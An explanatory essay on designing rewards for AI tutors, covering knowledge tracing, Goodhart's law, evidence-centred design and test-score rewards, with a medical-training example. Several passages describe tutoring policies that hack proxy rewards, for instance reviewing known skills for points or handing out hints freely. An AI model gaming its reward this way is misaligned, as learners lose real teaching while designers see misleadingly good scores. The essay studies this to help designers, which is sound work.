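# Choosing a reward for an AI that teaches: test scores, completion, time-on-task and the alternatives

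## What a reward function does in a teaching system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. Researchers have applied it to teaching since the 1960s, mostly to decide which exercise, explanation or flashcard a student should see next. In more than half of the controlled experiments up to 2018, the resulting policy beat every alternative tested. More recently, developers have used the same method to train language models that tutor in conversation. In both cases, someone first has to write the reward function, which is the rule that turns what happened in a lesson into the reward. The reward function is the training process's only source of information about what the designer meant by good teaching, and because nobody can observe learning directly, it has to use a proxy.

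### A tutor with three moves

A program that teaches children to add fractions with different denominators might have ten turns with each child. On each turn it could explain the method, quiz the child on it, or review, which here means setting a question on an older skill the child already has.

The state is whatever matters about the situation at a given turn, which here means whether the child has the new skill yet and how many turns remain. The three moves are the actions. The policy is the rule the program uses to choose its next action from what it knows about the learner. The reward function produces a number after each turn, and the horizon is how many turns those numbers are summed over. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total.

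An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the reward. Suppose one explanation gives a child who lacks a skill a 50% chance of acquiring it, and questions teach nothing. A child with the skill answers correctly 95% of the time, and a child without it guesses correctly 30% of the time. The designer gives the system one point per correct answer.

When one turn is left and the child lacks the skill, a quiz earns 0.3 points on average and an explanation earns nothing. Over ten turns, ten quizzes earn 3 points, while one explanation followed by nine quizzes earns about 5.6, so teaching becomes worthwhile when more turns remain. But the best policy under this reward is to spend the whole lesson on questions about a skill the child already has. Ten such questions earn 9.5 points, while any plan that includes an explanation averages at most 8.55.

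Suppose the system instead earns a single point at the end if the child has the new skill. The best policy is then to explain until the child has it. The child and the available moves are the same as before.

### Atkinson's four ingredients

Richard Atkinson, a psychologist at Stanford, gave the problem its general form in *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (1972). Before anyone can derive a best way of teaching, he argued, they need four things:

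1. a model of the learning process;
2. a list of the teaching actions open to the system;
3. a statement of the instructional objectives;
4. a scale that puts costs on the actions and payoffs on reaching the objectives.

These ingredients map onto a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a horizon. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the program's action. Atkinson's learning model supplies the states and the transition function, and his list of actions supplies the set of actions. The objectives and the scale together make the reward function, which is the value of what the student has learned minus the value of the resources used to teach it, often just time. "Markov" means that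 the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything in the student's history that still matters has to be part of the state.

Atkinson's first worked example shows that choosing the objective can be difficult. A school has a fixed amount of time on a computer reading program and must divide it among a class of first-graders. For each child, an equation fitted to an hour of earlier work predicts the end-of-year reading score from the minutes allotted. Atkinson computed the best division under each of four objectives and compared it with giving every child equal time.

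Maximising the class average raised the predicted average by 15%, but it also raised the variance of the scores by roughly 15%, because the fast learners pulled far ahead. Minimising the variance reduced it by 12%, and maximising the number of children at grade level reduced the variance by 10%, but both lowered the average. The fourth objective, which Atkinson preferred, was to maximise the average without letting the variance exceed what it would have been with no computer teaching. It gave an 8% higher average and 6% less variance than equal shares. The children, the equation and the total minutes were the same in all four cases. Nobody had tried any of this in a classroom, so the percentages depend on the equation being accurate.

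### When the state is hidden

The fractions tutor's state included whether the child had the skill, but a real tutor sees only the child's answers. A designer could define the state as whether the last answer was right and still have an ordinary Markov decision process. The system could then aim for nothing better than right answers, which students can get by guessing or through slightly wrong reasoning.

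The partially observable Markov decision process deals with this by adding an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation (a right or wrong answer) in each hidden state. The program keeps a running estimate of the probability of each hidden state and uses these probabilities to choose its actions. Research on teaching contributed to this theory. Richard Smallwood's earlier results on optimal teaching strategies prompted the 1971 dissertation by Edward Sondik, whom he supervised, on planning in such processes.

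The best-known model of hidden knowledge in tutoring software is Bayesian knowledge tracing. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describe an early version, which they adapted from Atkinson's procedure for a tutor that taught programming languages. Each skill is either learned or unlearned, and the model has no forgetting. It needs four probabilities:

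- that the student has the skill before the first exercise;
- that a student without the skill acquires it at any one exercise;
- that a student without the skill guesses correctly;
- that a student with the skill slips and answers wrongly.

*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) uses sample values of 0.36 for the probability that the student already has the skill, 0.1 for learning it from an exercise, 0.3 for guessing correctly without it, and 0.05 for slipping despite having it. If the student answers the first question correctly, either the student had the skill and did not slip, with probability 0.36 × 0.95 = 0.342, or lacked it and guessed, with probability 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.192. The probability that the student had the skill is therefore 0.342 / (0.342 + 0.192), or about 0.64. The model then adds the chance that a student who lacked the skill learned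 it from the exercise, which raises the mastery estimate to 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.1, or about 0.68. A wrong answer would have given an estimate of about 0.13. A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.88, and a third to 0.96.

The parameters need to be chosen with some care. Van de Sande shows that if the guess and slip probabilities add up to more than 1, a correct answer lowers the estimate and a wrong answer raises it.

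### Two rewards that sound alike

Knowledge tracing is a model of learning, so it covers only the first of Atkinson's ingredients. Tutors that use it usually add a stopping rule. Corbett and Anderson's tutor kept setting exercises until its mastery estimate for every skill in the section reached 0.95. In reinforcement learning terms, that rule implicitly gives one point whenever a mastery estimate passes 0.95. A similar reward, one point for each skill the student has actually learned, can lead to different teaching.

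In an example with the same sample values, a student has time for one more exercise. The student has just answered two questions on skill A correctly, so the estimate for that skill is 0.88. Skill B has not been practiced yet, and its estimate is still 0.36.

| Last exercise goes to | Expected reward for passing 0.95 | Expected gain in skills actually learned |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A (estimate 0.88) | 0.87 | 0.012 |
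| Skill B (estimate 0.36) | 0 | 0.064 |

One more correct answer on A would raise the estimate above the threshold, and the modelled chance of that is 87%. No answer on B can raise its estimate that far in one step, so the policy chooses A under the first reward. But the student very probably has skill A already, so the exercise would teach little, and the first reward would mostly be given for confirming what the student knows. The expected learning on B is about five times as large, so the policy chooses B under the second reward.

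A designer can't compute the second reward directly because the learned state is hidden, and has to rely on the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong, or on a later test. If an exercise offers only two options, a student who knows nothing and learns nothing has a one-in-eight chance of three correct answers in a row, but a model with a guess rate of 0.3 puts that chance at about one in 37. A policy free to choose among exercises could collect a lot of reward from that discrepancy.

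Corbett and Anderson found signs that a mastery estimate of 0.95 did not mean the same thing for every student. Twenty-five students worked through 40 required Lisp exercises and then as many remedial ones as the tutor assigned, from 1 to 49. If the estimates had been right, the number of exercises a student needed to reach the threshold should not have predicted their score on the later quiz. But students who had needed more exercises did worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Part of this may have other causes, since the quiz used a different coding environment and study habits vary. But the tutor also applied the same four values for a given skill to every student, which would lead it to overestimate slower students' mastery and let them stop too soon. Any policy that maximises the mastery estimate would have the same error.

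### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer uses in place of learning, which nobody can observe. Correct answers and the mastery estimate are both proxies. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. One of its examples is degree results, where the more everyone expects an upper second, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another.

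In reinforcement learning, Goodhart's law predicts that as a program optimises a proxy harder, performance on the true objective first improves, then peaks and declines. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested this in many small artificial environments, such as grid worlds and randomly generated decision processes, pairing a true reward with proxies at varying distances from it. The rise and fall appeared in 19.3% of the experiments. None of these was a teaching task, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a tutor would go wrong, but it suggests the effect is common but not inevitable.

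A proxy can also be misleading from the start. In Atkinson's second example, students learned 84 German words under three methods of choosing the next word to practise: random order, the student's own choice, and a model that selected words the student was close to learning permanently. During the session the random-order group gave the most correct answers and the model's group the fewest, because the model kept selecting words they did not know. On a test a week later the model's group scored 79%, the self-directed group 58% and the random-order group 38%. A reward based on correct answers during the session would have ranked the three methods in the reverse order of their later test scores.

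Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy by behaviour that does not serve the goal the proxy stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected total that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) for its total under the proxy. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

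J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means the proxy ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. With the fractions tutor, for example, reviewing for the whole lesson produces 9.5 correct answers and no new skill, while one explanation and nine quizzes produce 5.6 correct answers and a 50% chance of the new skill.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackability is very hard to avoid. Over the full set of policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Less trivial exceptions always exist when the set of policies is limited. Calling a reward "hackable" is therefore a weak criticism, because it applies to practically every reward anyone would write for a tutor and doesn't establish whether training will arrive at the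 bad policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier to use in practice. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts a new policy as reward hacking if it gets less true reward than the base policy. For a school, the natural base policy is the teaching its students get now.

According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and changing the objective typically fixes them. But someone has to notice the problem first, which is hard when a tutor's students get 95% of their questions right and the tutor seems to be working.

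Reward hacking is different from a more familiar problem for teachers, the student who games the tutor. A student may click through the hints until the answer appears, or try every option in turn. Karwowski and colleagues themselves introduce Goodhart's law with students who cheat in exams. But these students have their own motives, such as finishing or getting a grade, and would behave the same way with a tutor that had never been trained. In reward hacking, the exploit is in the tutor's policy, and the student may be entirely sincere. A designer can limit hints or detect rapid guessing to address gaming by students, but has to change the reward or restrain the optimisation to address reward hacking. Each problem can make the other worse. If students extract answers from hints and the reward counts correct answers, training will favour a policy that hands out hints freely.

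### No agreed way to choose

*AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026) reviews adaptive systems in training games for fields such as healthcare and defence. It concludes that there is no agreed method for specifying an educationally valid reward function when the skill is complex, and that each of the usual proxies (assessment scores, task completion, time-on-task) brings its own biases. It suggests that a policy could repeat near-identical scenarios until learners succeed by pattern matching, favour easy and engaging material that keeps people active, or give so many hints that learners fail without them. These failures are hypothetical, but all three follow from how the reward is calculated, much as the fractions tutor's endless review does.

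This difficulty is old. Atkinson thought the costs and returns of teaching were fairly easy to specify in the short term but "virtually intractable over the long term". He could avoid the problem with German vocabulary, because the number of words a student can translate a week later closely measures what a vocabulary course is meant to achieve. Nobody has a comparable count for clinical judgement or for writing a good argument.

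## Write down what the learner should be able to do

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tutor to teach clinical judgement by giving trainee doctors simulated patients to practise on. The trainees will soon join ward rounds, where a team goes from bed to bed deciding what is wrong with each patient and what to do next. The tutor's designer could give it one point whenever a trainee names the right diagnosis. This is the obvious way to measure clinical judgement, and it looks reasonable.

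To judge that reward, the designer needs to state the goal without mentioning any measure. The statement should say what a trainee should be able to do, for which patients, how long after training and with what help. The delay and the help are easy to leave out, and a reward can go badly wrong without them.

### Doing well in practice is not the same as learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments that distinguish performance from learning, which teachers easily confuse. Performance is what a tutor can see a learner do during or just after training, and it fluctuates. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets the learner use a skill later and in other situations. During a lesson, a tutor can record only performance.

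Scores in practice and scores on a later test can move in opposite directions, as they did for Atkinson's students of German. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found the same with high school mathematics students who practised with ChatGPT. These students solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who practised alone, but scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic, according to KQED's article about the trial, *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Another group used a version of ChatGPT that gave hints without giving away the answer. They solved 127% more practice problems than the students working alone, but did no better on the test.

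A reward based on correct practice answers would have ranked both versions of ChatGPT above having no tutor, though neither improved test scores.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in adults after a session of about 13 minutes. Participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that gave the answer on request. Everyone then did three more problems without it. The AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants could pass that filter by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment using an unaided pre-test as the filter, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which is the more believable result.

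A designer can't easily correct for this afterwards. In a logic-puzzle experiment, Wu, Belem and Fu (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026) tried to predict how well people who had asked an AI for help would do without it. Predictions based on their assisted performance were too high. A mastery estimate that counted assisted answers as unaided would probably have the same bias.

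*The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) includes an experiment in which college students learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Some practised one kind at a time, and others got all four mixed together. The students who practised one kind at a time solved more problems during practice, but the students with mixed problems did far better a week later.

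*Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer and Hartwig, 2023) explains the reversal with a problem in which a bug crawls 24 cm east and then 7 cm north, and a student must find how far it is from where it started. The arithmetic is easy once the student thinks of Pythagoras, but the question doesn't mention a triangle. If the last nine problems all used Pythagoras, the student never has to think of it. The paper also describes a trial in 54 seventh-grade classrooms where every student got the same problems over several months and only the order differed. On a surprise test about a month after the last review, the classes with mostly mixed practice scored 61% and those with mostly sorted practice scored 38%.

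A trainee doctor who spends the morning on heart failure cases is in the same position. By the fourth patient, they know the diagnosis before reading the notes, but the policy is still rewarded when they get it right.

Learning can also continue when performance has no room left to improve. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment in which people studied word lists until they could recall every word. Some stopped there. Others continued until they had done twice as many study trials, and they remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. A reward for correct answers during practice would have shown no benefit from the extra study.

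### Retention, transfer and unaided performance

Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years, and transfer as applying them wherever they are relevant, not only in situations that match the training. Unaided performance is what someone can do once help is removed. A specification needs a separate line for each, because a trainee can have one without the others. One trainee might still recognise the pneumonia case they practised three months ago but miss pneumonia in a confused elderly patient with no cough. Another might diagnose both patients, but only while the tutor suggests what to ask.

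Near transfer means using a skill on a closely similar task, such as a new simulated patient with a familiar disease. Hatala, Brooks and Norman (2003), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, tested this with 66 first-year medical students learning to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Everyone practised on the same 12 traces, but one group got them sorted by diagnosis and the other got them mixed. On six new traces, the mixed group scored 47% and the sorted group 30%. The researchers assigned students by teaching session rather than strictly at random, though the mixed group came earlier in the course and so probably knew less at the start. Students took the test right after the two-hour session, so the result is evidence of near transfer but not of retention.

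Far transfer is harder to pin down. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that a century of debate about whether it happens made little progress because researchers were comparing different things. They propose nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance that counts as transfer (speed or accuracy, for example), and how much the learner has to remember without prompting. The other six concern the context:

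- the subject;
- the physical place;
- the time that has passed;
- the purpose of the activity;
- whether other people are involved;
- the form of the task, such as writing or speaking.

They think it is a mistake to look for one overall effect size for far transfer.

When a trainee moves from a simulated patient on a laptop to a real one, the subject stays the same but the other five aspects of the context change. The trainee is at a bedside, months later, caring for someone who is actually ill while a senior doctor listens, and has to talk and examine rather than type. A claim that the training transfers to the ward therefore covers all five changes. If trainees do badly on the ward, the designer won't know which change was responsible unless some of the tests vary them separately.

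The specification should also leave open how the learner practises. In an experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, children who had thrown beanbags at a target from two and four feet were more accurate at three feet than children who had practised only at three feet. The tutor is free to discover this if the specified goal is accuracy at three feet, but not if it is practice at three feet.

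Whoever writes the claim has to choose how much help the learner may use. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, found that students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than students without one, and more accurately than the model alone. If the ward's doctors will always have such a model, diagnosing well with it is a sensible goal. But the trial tested those students while they were using the model, so it gives no evidence of what they could do afterwards without it. A hospital that wants doctors to diagnose well both with and without the model should write a claim for each and test them separately.

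### What makes a skill complex

Each German word in Atkinson's experiment had an accepted translation, and a student could learn it more or less independently of the others. Diagnosis is more complex in four ways that make a reward harder to write.

The parts of the skill interact. The diagnoses a trainee is considering determine which tests they order, and the results change which diagnoses they consider. Waechter, Kusnoor and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, studied a program used by 1,066 students at five North American medical schools. Students typed in up to five possible diagnoses, marked which findings made each one more or less likely, and saw a test result only if they had ordered the test. A student who never thinks of a blood clot in the lung won't order the scan for it, so a designer who rewards every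 step separately may penalise that one early omission several times.

There are also several acceptable ways to proceed. Two good doctors may ask different questions and order different tests. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Optimize the Policies of an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Georgila, Core and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a program that teaches counselling skills to future US Army officers. The paper calls interpersonal skills an "ill-defined domain". Nobody can check a reply to an upset soldier as they would an equation, and a reply can be partly right and partly wrong.

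Uncertainty also makes scores depend partly on luck. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have disease A, 30% have disease B, and no test available that night can tell the two apart. If the diseases are equally dangerous, a careful trainee diagnoses A in all these patients and is wrong for 30% of them. For any one patient, a trainee who diagnosed B for a bad reason has a 30% chance of getting the point instead. The luck averages out over hundreds of cases, but a trainee may do only 20.

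Finally, there may be no answer key. Some patients leave hospital without a firm diagnosis, and even a firm diagnosis doesn't settle whether the reasoning was good. Waechter and colleagues could score reasoning automatically because two or three experts had written a scorecard for each case. The researchers had also chosen typical presentations of common diseases, where experts presumably agree most easily. Unusual cases demand more judgement and are also the hardest to write a scorecard for.

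### The argument from a score to a claim

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the US, argued in the 1980s that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from test scores and the uses they make of them, although people often treat it as a property of the test. The same diagnosis test might justify saying that a trainee knows the common diseases but not leaving that trainee in charge of a ward at night. Messick named two main ways a score can mislead. It can leave out part of the skill (construct underrepresentation), or it can depend on something other than the skill, such as familiarity with the simulator (construct-irrelevant variance).

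Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, made this into a working method. Whoever wants to use a score writes out each step between the score and the conclusion, and then looks for evidence, especially on the doubtful steps. For the final-diagnosis score, the steps would be:

1. **Scoring.** The program marks the trainee's answer correctly, even if they typed an unusual name for the disease.
2. **Generalisation.** The trainee would get a similar score on another set of similar cases.
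3. **Extrapolation.** Trainees who score well also do well with real patients.
4. **Decision.** The score is good enough for the use someone wants to make of it.

Waechter and colleagues' data help most with generalisation, since their students completed an average of about 14 cases each. They say it is unclear how well the results carry over to real clinical settings, and they had no other assessment to compare them with. The schools also encouraged students to work in groups and search the internet, which may be good teaching but makes it unclear whether a score reflects one trainee's ability.

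The decision step matters most for a reward function. A medical school might have good evidence for using the score to identify students who need extra help. Training a policy on the same score is a different use. Because of Goodhart's law, the earlier evidence may not carry over, so the designer needs a new argument for it.

### Claim, evidence, task

Evidence-centred design starts with the goal and works towards the data needed to measure it. If designers start with the data instead, for example by rewarding the final diagnosis because the simulator already records it, the goal becomes whatever the reward measures. *A Brief Introduction to Evidence-Centered Design* (Mislevy, Almond and Lukas, 2003) sets out the approach. The Educational Testing Service and Cisco, the networking company, have both used versions of it, according to *Implications of Evidence Centered Design for Educational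 Testing* (2006).

*Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) describes assessment as reasoning from a few things that students say, do or make to what they know more broadly. The designer starts with a claim about the learner, then asks what behaviour would be evidence for it, and only then looks for a task that would bring out that behaviour. In the paper's terms, the student model covers what to measure, the evidence model covers how to measure it, and the task model covers where to measure it.

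The hospital might fill this in as follows. The delays are only examples. The trainee works without the tutor and sees patients they haven't seen before, in mixed order.

| Claim: the trainee can... | Evidence | Task | Delay and permitted help | Does a final-diagnosis score include it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the facts | Asks and examines for findings that would separate the likely causes | Interview and examine an actor playing a patient | 4 weeks; none | No |
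| Keep the right possibilities open | Lists plausible causes, including dangerous ones, and revises the list | Simulated patient revealed in stages, with typed answers | 4 weeks; none | Only the top choice |
| Justify a diagnosis | Links findings to the causes they support or count against | Same patient; two doctors mark the reasoning | 4 weeks; none | No |
| Choose tests | Orders tests that could change the decision, and few others | Same patient; results only on request | 4 weeks; normal laboratory ranges | Only if a missing test leads to a wrong answer |
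| Name the most probable diagnosis | Gives the answer the findings best support | 20 simulated patients, some of them untypical | 4 weeks and 6 months; none | Yes, but usually without the delay |
| Recognise uncertainty | Is right about as often as their stated confidence implies, and calls a senior doctor when necessary | Patients whose findings conflict | 4 weeks; may call a senior doctor | No |
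| Do all this on a ward | Senior doctors' ratings over many patients | Supervised ward rounds | 3 months; whatever the ward normally allows | No |

Waechter and colleagues' results suggest how much the last column matters. Over 20 cases, the share of wrong diagnoses fell from 27% to 9%, but by then students were still getting only 46.5% of the available points for justifying their diagnoses and 64.5% for ordering tests. A policy rewarded for final diagnoses could have gained at most nine more percentage points, even though students were still missing more than half of the justification points.

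The final diagnosis does carry some information about the reasoning, since students who justified their diagnoses better were also more likely to get them right. But being right 91% of the time doesn't show that the students reasoned well enough, or that the scorecards were too strict. These were typical cases of common diseases, which a student can often get right just by recognising the pattern, and the students could also look things up or ask a friend.

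A learner can also reach the right answer by ordering every available test, and a score based only on the final diagnosis doesn't penalize that. Waechter and colleagues deducted points for excessive or inappropriate tests to stop students from gaming the system this way. The table's line about choosing tests includes the same idea.

Some lines of the specification will have no practical measure. Waechter and colleagues left out history-taking and physical examination, partly because simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones in an examination. Tripathi and Kapralos note that simulating touch in training games takes complex and expensive equipment. The designer should keep these lines anyway, because without them the reward will look complete and nobody will think to check whether trainees can still examine a patient.

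### Who sets the goal, and does motivation count?

The table leaves open who has the authority to write it. The trainee may mainly want to pass an exam. The senior doctor who teaches them may care most about careful reasoning, while the hospital wants fewer missed diagnoses and perhaps shorter stays. These goals overlap a lot, but each would emphasize different lines of the table. Data can't determine which lines to emphasize, just as Atkinson's equation couldn't determine whether a school should prefer a higher average or a narrower spread.

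The case for letting learners decide is that it is their time and their career, and they may have reasons that a designer doesn't know about. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the people with an AI assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. These were online participants whose pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved. Some of them may not have wanted to get better at fractions, in which case the assistant may have done everything they wanted from it.

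A tutor could accept a student's goal and still overrule their choice of exercises. Atkinson's model did roughly this when it outperformed the students who chose which words to study. The usual objection to letting learners set the goal is that they are bad judges of learning. Rohrer and Hartwig cite a study in which college students designed the practice schedule they thought would teach them most, and mostly chose to group similar problems together. This shows that students misjudge how to learn, but not that they are wrong about what they want to be able to do.

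A trainee doctor's bad diagnosis can harm patients, so it seems reasonable for the hospital to set a minimum that every trainee has to meet, and for trainees and their teachers to decide what to aim for beyond it. There is much less reason for anyone else to set a minimum for someone learning Italian before a holiday.

A similar question is whether motivation is a goal in itself. One view is that it matters only because motivated students learn more, so a reward should include it only if it leads to learning. The other is that wanting to continue is part of a good education. Tripathi and Kapralos cite Bloom's taxonomy, a standard classification of educational goals, which treats attitudes, values and motivation as a separate domain of learning. Liu and colleagues measured persistence separately from correct answers, by counting how often people skipped a problem. In their first experiment,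 people who had lost access to the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, and the control group skipped 11%. In the second, the difference was smaller (10% against 7%) and could have been due to chance.

Whether a tutor's reward worked can depend on what learners are meant to be able to do. Georgila and colleagues trained a counselling tutor with a reward that included gains in learners' confidence alongside test and exercise scores, and compared the trained policy with the existing hand-written rules in a study of 72 undergraduates. The trained policy gave each learner about 43 messages, against 5 under the old rules. Confidence rose by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.08 under the old rules, but the difference in learning gains was small and not statistically significant. The policy therefore made some progress if confidence is one of the goals, but there is no clear evidence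 yet that it helps if confidence is only a means to better counselling.

Georgila and colleagues argue that confidence is especially important for interpersonal skills, because many errors come from people who know what to do but don't dare to do it. A trainee on a ward round can face this problem after noticing that the findings don't fit the senior doctor's diagnosis and having to decide whether to say so. Georgila and colleagues also acknowledge that learners might simply feel they have learned more when they see more messages. A questionnaire about confidence would be weak evidence that the trainee would speak up. A better test would be a simulated round in which the senior doctor is wrong about some patients and right about others, with the trainee scored on both.

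## Using test scores as the reward

The designer could turn several lines of the hospital's specification into a scored test. Suppose the designer starts with ten simulated patients, whom trainees diagnose without help once before the tutoring and once after. The designer still has to decide how to turn the two scores into one number, which patients to include, and who chooses them.

### Raw score, gain or normalised gain

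The simplest reward is the raw post-test score. An alternative is the learning gain, the post-test score minus the pre-test score, which adjusts for trainees who arrive knowing a lot and will score well whatever the tutor does. Both rewards rank tutoring policies in the same order on average, as long as every policy meets similar trainees and all of them take both tests. The tutor can't change a trainee's pre-test score, so subtracting it lowers every policy's average by the same amount.

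Subtracting the pre-test score removes the noise from differences in what trainees knew at the start, but adds the pre-test's own random error. So gain is the steadier signal when trainees start at very different levels, and the raw score may be steadier when they start at similar levels.

Test score gains on different material are hard to compare. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a review of how American schools use test results, warn against comparing raw gains across grade levels because the expected gain differs by grade. If a tutor rewarded for raw gains could choose its own topic, it would have a reason to choose the one where scores rise fastest.

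Normalised learning gain divides the gain by the room the learner had left to improve. With scores written as fractions of full marks, it is

(post − pre) / (1 − pre).

A trainee who goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap, and gets 0.5. The formula is meant to make strong and weak starters comparable, but it weights them very differently:

| Pre-test | Post-test | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
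| 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.11 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

One patient more or fewer counts nine times as much for the trainee who started at 0.9 as for one who started at 0.1. If the trainee who started at 0.9 gets one fewer patient right, the loss cancels out the gain of a beginner who went from zero to full marks. The scale is also lopsided, since nobody can score above +1 but a trainee who starts at 0.9 can score as low as −9. The formula divides by zero for a trainee who starts with full marks.

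If the tutor also had to divide a senior doctor's time among the trainees, this reward would favour giving it to the strongest. It would also discourage the tutor from showing a strong trainee anything unsettling shortly before the post-test, such as a disease that makes them doubt a diagnosis they usually get right.

Researchers use the term "normalized learning gain" loosely, so the formula is worth checking. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* (Zainal Azhar, Segal and Gal) uses it for the plain difference between post-test and pre-test scores.

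Another option is to reward only passing. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, American states judged schools by the percentage of pupils above a proficiency mark, which gave teachers a reason to concentrate on pupils just below it. According to Ho and Polikoff, some studies found that teachers did this, though others could not find the pattern in test results. Delaware later used a points table that gave partial credit. A school earned 150 points when a pupil moved from the lowest level to the next, and 300 when a pupil moved from just below proficient to proficient. Improvement beyond proficiency earned nothing extra. An AI teacher trained on either reward would have the same reason to neglect the pupils furthest from the mark.

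### Noise and ceilings

On a test of only ten patients, a trainee who can diagnose half of all such patients will score anywhere from 3 to 7 about nine times in ten. If two policies truly differ by 0.05 in average gain, about 160 trainees have to go through each policy before the difference is twice its standard error, even with no other source of noise. Differences between trainees raise that number, and training the AI requires comparing many more than two ways of teaching.

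Random error also produces regression to the mean. If the same trainee has a bad day and scores 2 on the pre-test, the best guess for the post-test is still 5, a gain of 0.3 with no teaching. This does little harm when the policy tries different lessons on trainees with the same pre-test score, because it inflates the reward for every lesson equally. It is more of a problem if the hospital sends every low scorer to one remedial module and then credits the module with the rise.

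Random error distorts the average normalised gain. Suppose a trainee has an 80% chance of success with each patient and learns nothing. Their plain gain averages zero, but their normalised gain averages about −0.15, even excluding perfect pre-tests, for which the formula is undefined. For a trainee with a 20% chance, the average is about −0.03. A lucky pre-test score will probably be followed by a lower one, and the formula magnifies that drop because it divides by a smaller number when the pre-test score is high. A tutor that did nothing would therefore seem to harm strong trainees.

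Test scores can also miss learning because of a ceiling effect. A trainee who correctly diagnoses all ten patients before the tutoring can't score higher afterwards, however much they learn.

### A reward built from two tests

Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, trained a policy on real learners with a reward based on test scores. The course taught elementary linear algebra to Amazon employees. Learners took a six-question test, and then the policy assigned activities one at a time from a pool of 12 videos, written explanations, worked examples and practice questions. The policy also determined when to stop, and learners then answered the same six questions again. They got no feedback on their test answers until the end.

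For a learner who finished, the total reward was

1 + (questions wrong before and right after) − 0.2 × (activities assigned).

The 0.2 means that an activity is worth assigning if it leads to one more improved question for every five learners who do it.

Bassen and colleagues did not penalize the policy when a learner answered a question correctly before the lesson and incorrectly after it. They wanted the policy to ignore lucky guesses and careless slips, and it learned faster and more consistently on simulated learners as a result. But the policy would also receive no penalty for a lesson that confused people about something they already knew.

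Counting questions that go from wrong to right, but ignoring those that go from right to wrong, can also undervalue good teaching. Suppose a learner half-understands the material and has a 50% chance of getting each of six questions right. If they learn nothing, an average of 1.5 questions will still count as improved by chance. If teaching raises their accuracy to 95%, the average is 2.85. Teaching therefore adds only 1.35 to the reward, although the learner now answers an average of 2.7 more questions correctly. Because the penalty for each activity stays the same, the policy may stop teaching too early.

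The test also had a low ceiling. When a learner got all six questions right at the start, the policy had nothing to gain and lost 0.2 for every activity, so it did best by assigning only the one compulsory activity and then the test. Over the last 200 learners, the policy assigned 0.6 fewer activities for each extra question a learner got right on the pre-test. That is sensible if the six questions cover everything the course should teach. Some learners were glad to skip what they knew, but others complained of being bored or of getting only a couple of short videos.

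The policy worked by the usual measure. The researchers randomly assigned 1,830 learners to it, 91 to a fixed sequence of all 12 activities, and 66 to a version where they chose their own activities. The policy went from assigning about ten activities per learner to about four. Its learners had larger gains (here simply post-test score minus pre-test score) than those who followed the fixed sequence, and similar gains to those who chose their own activities.

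These comparisons include only people who took the post-test. More learners dropped out when they had to choose their own activities, and Bassen and colleagues suspect that this group's strong gains came partly from losing its less motivated members.

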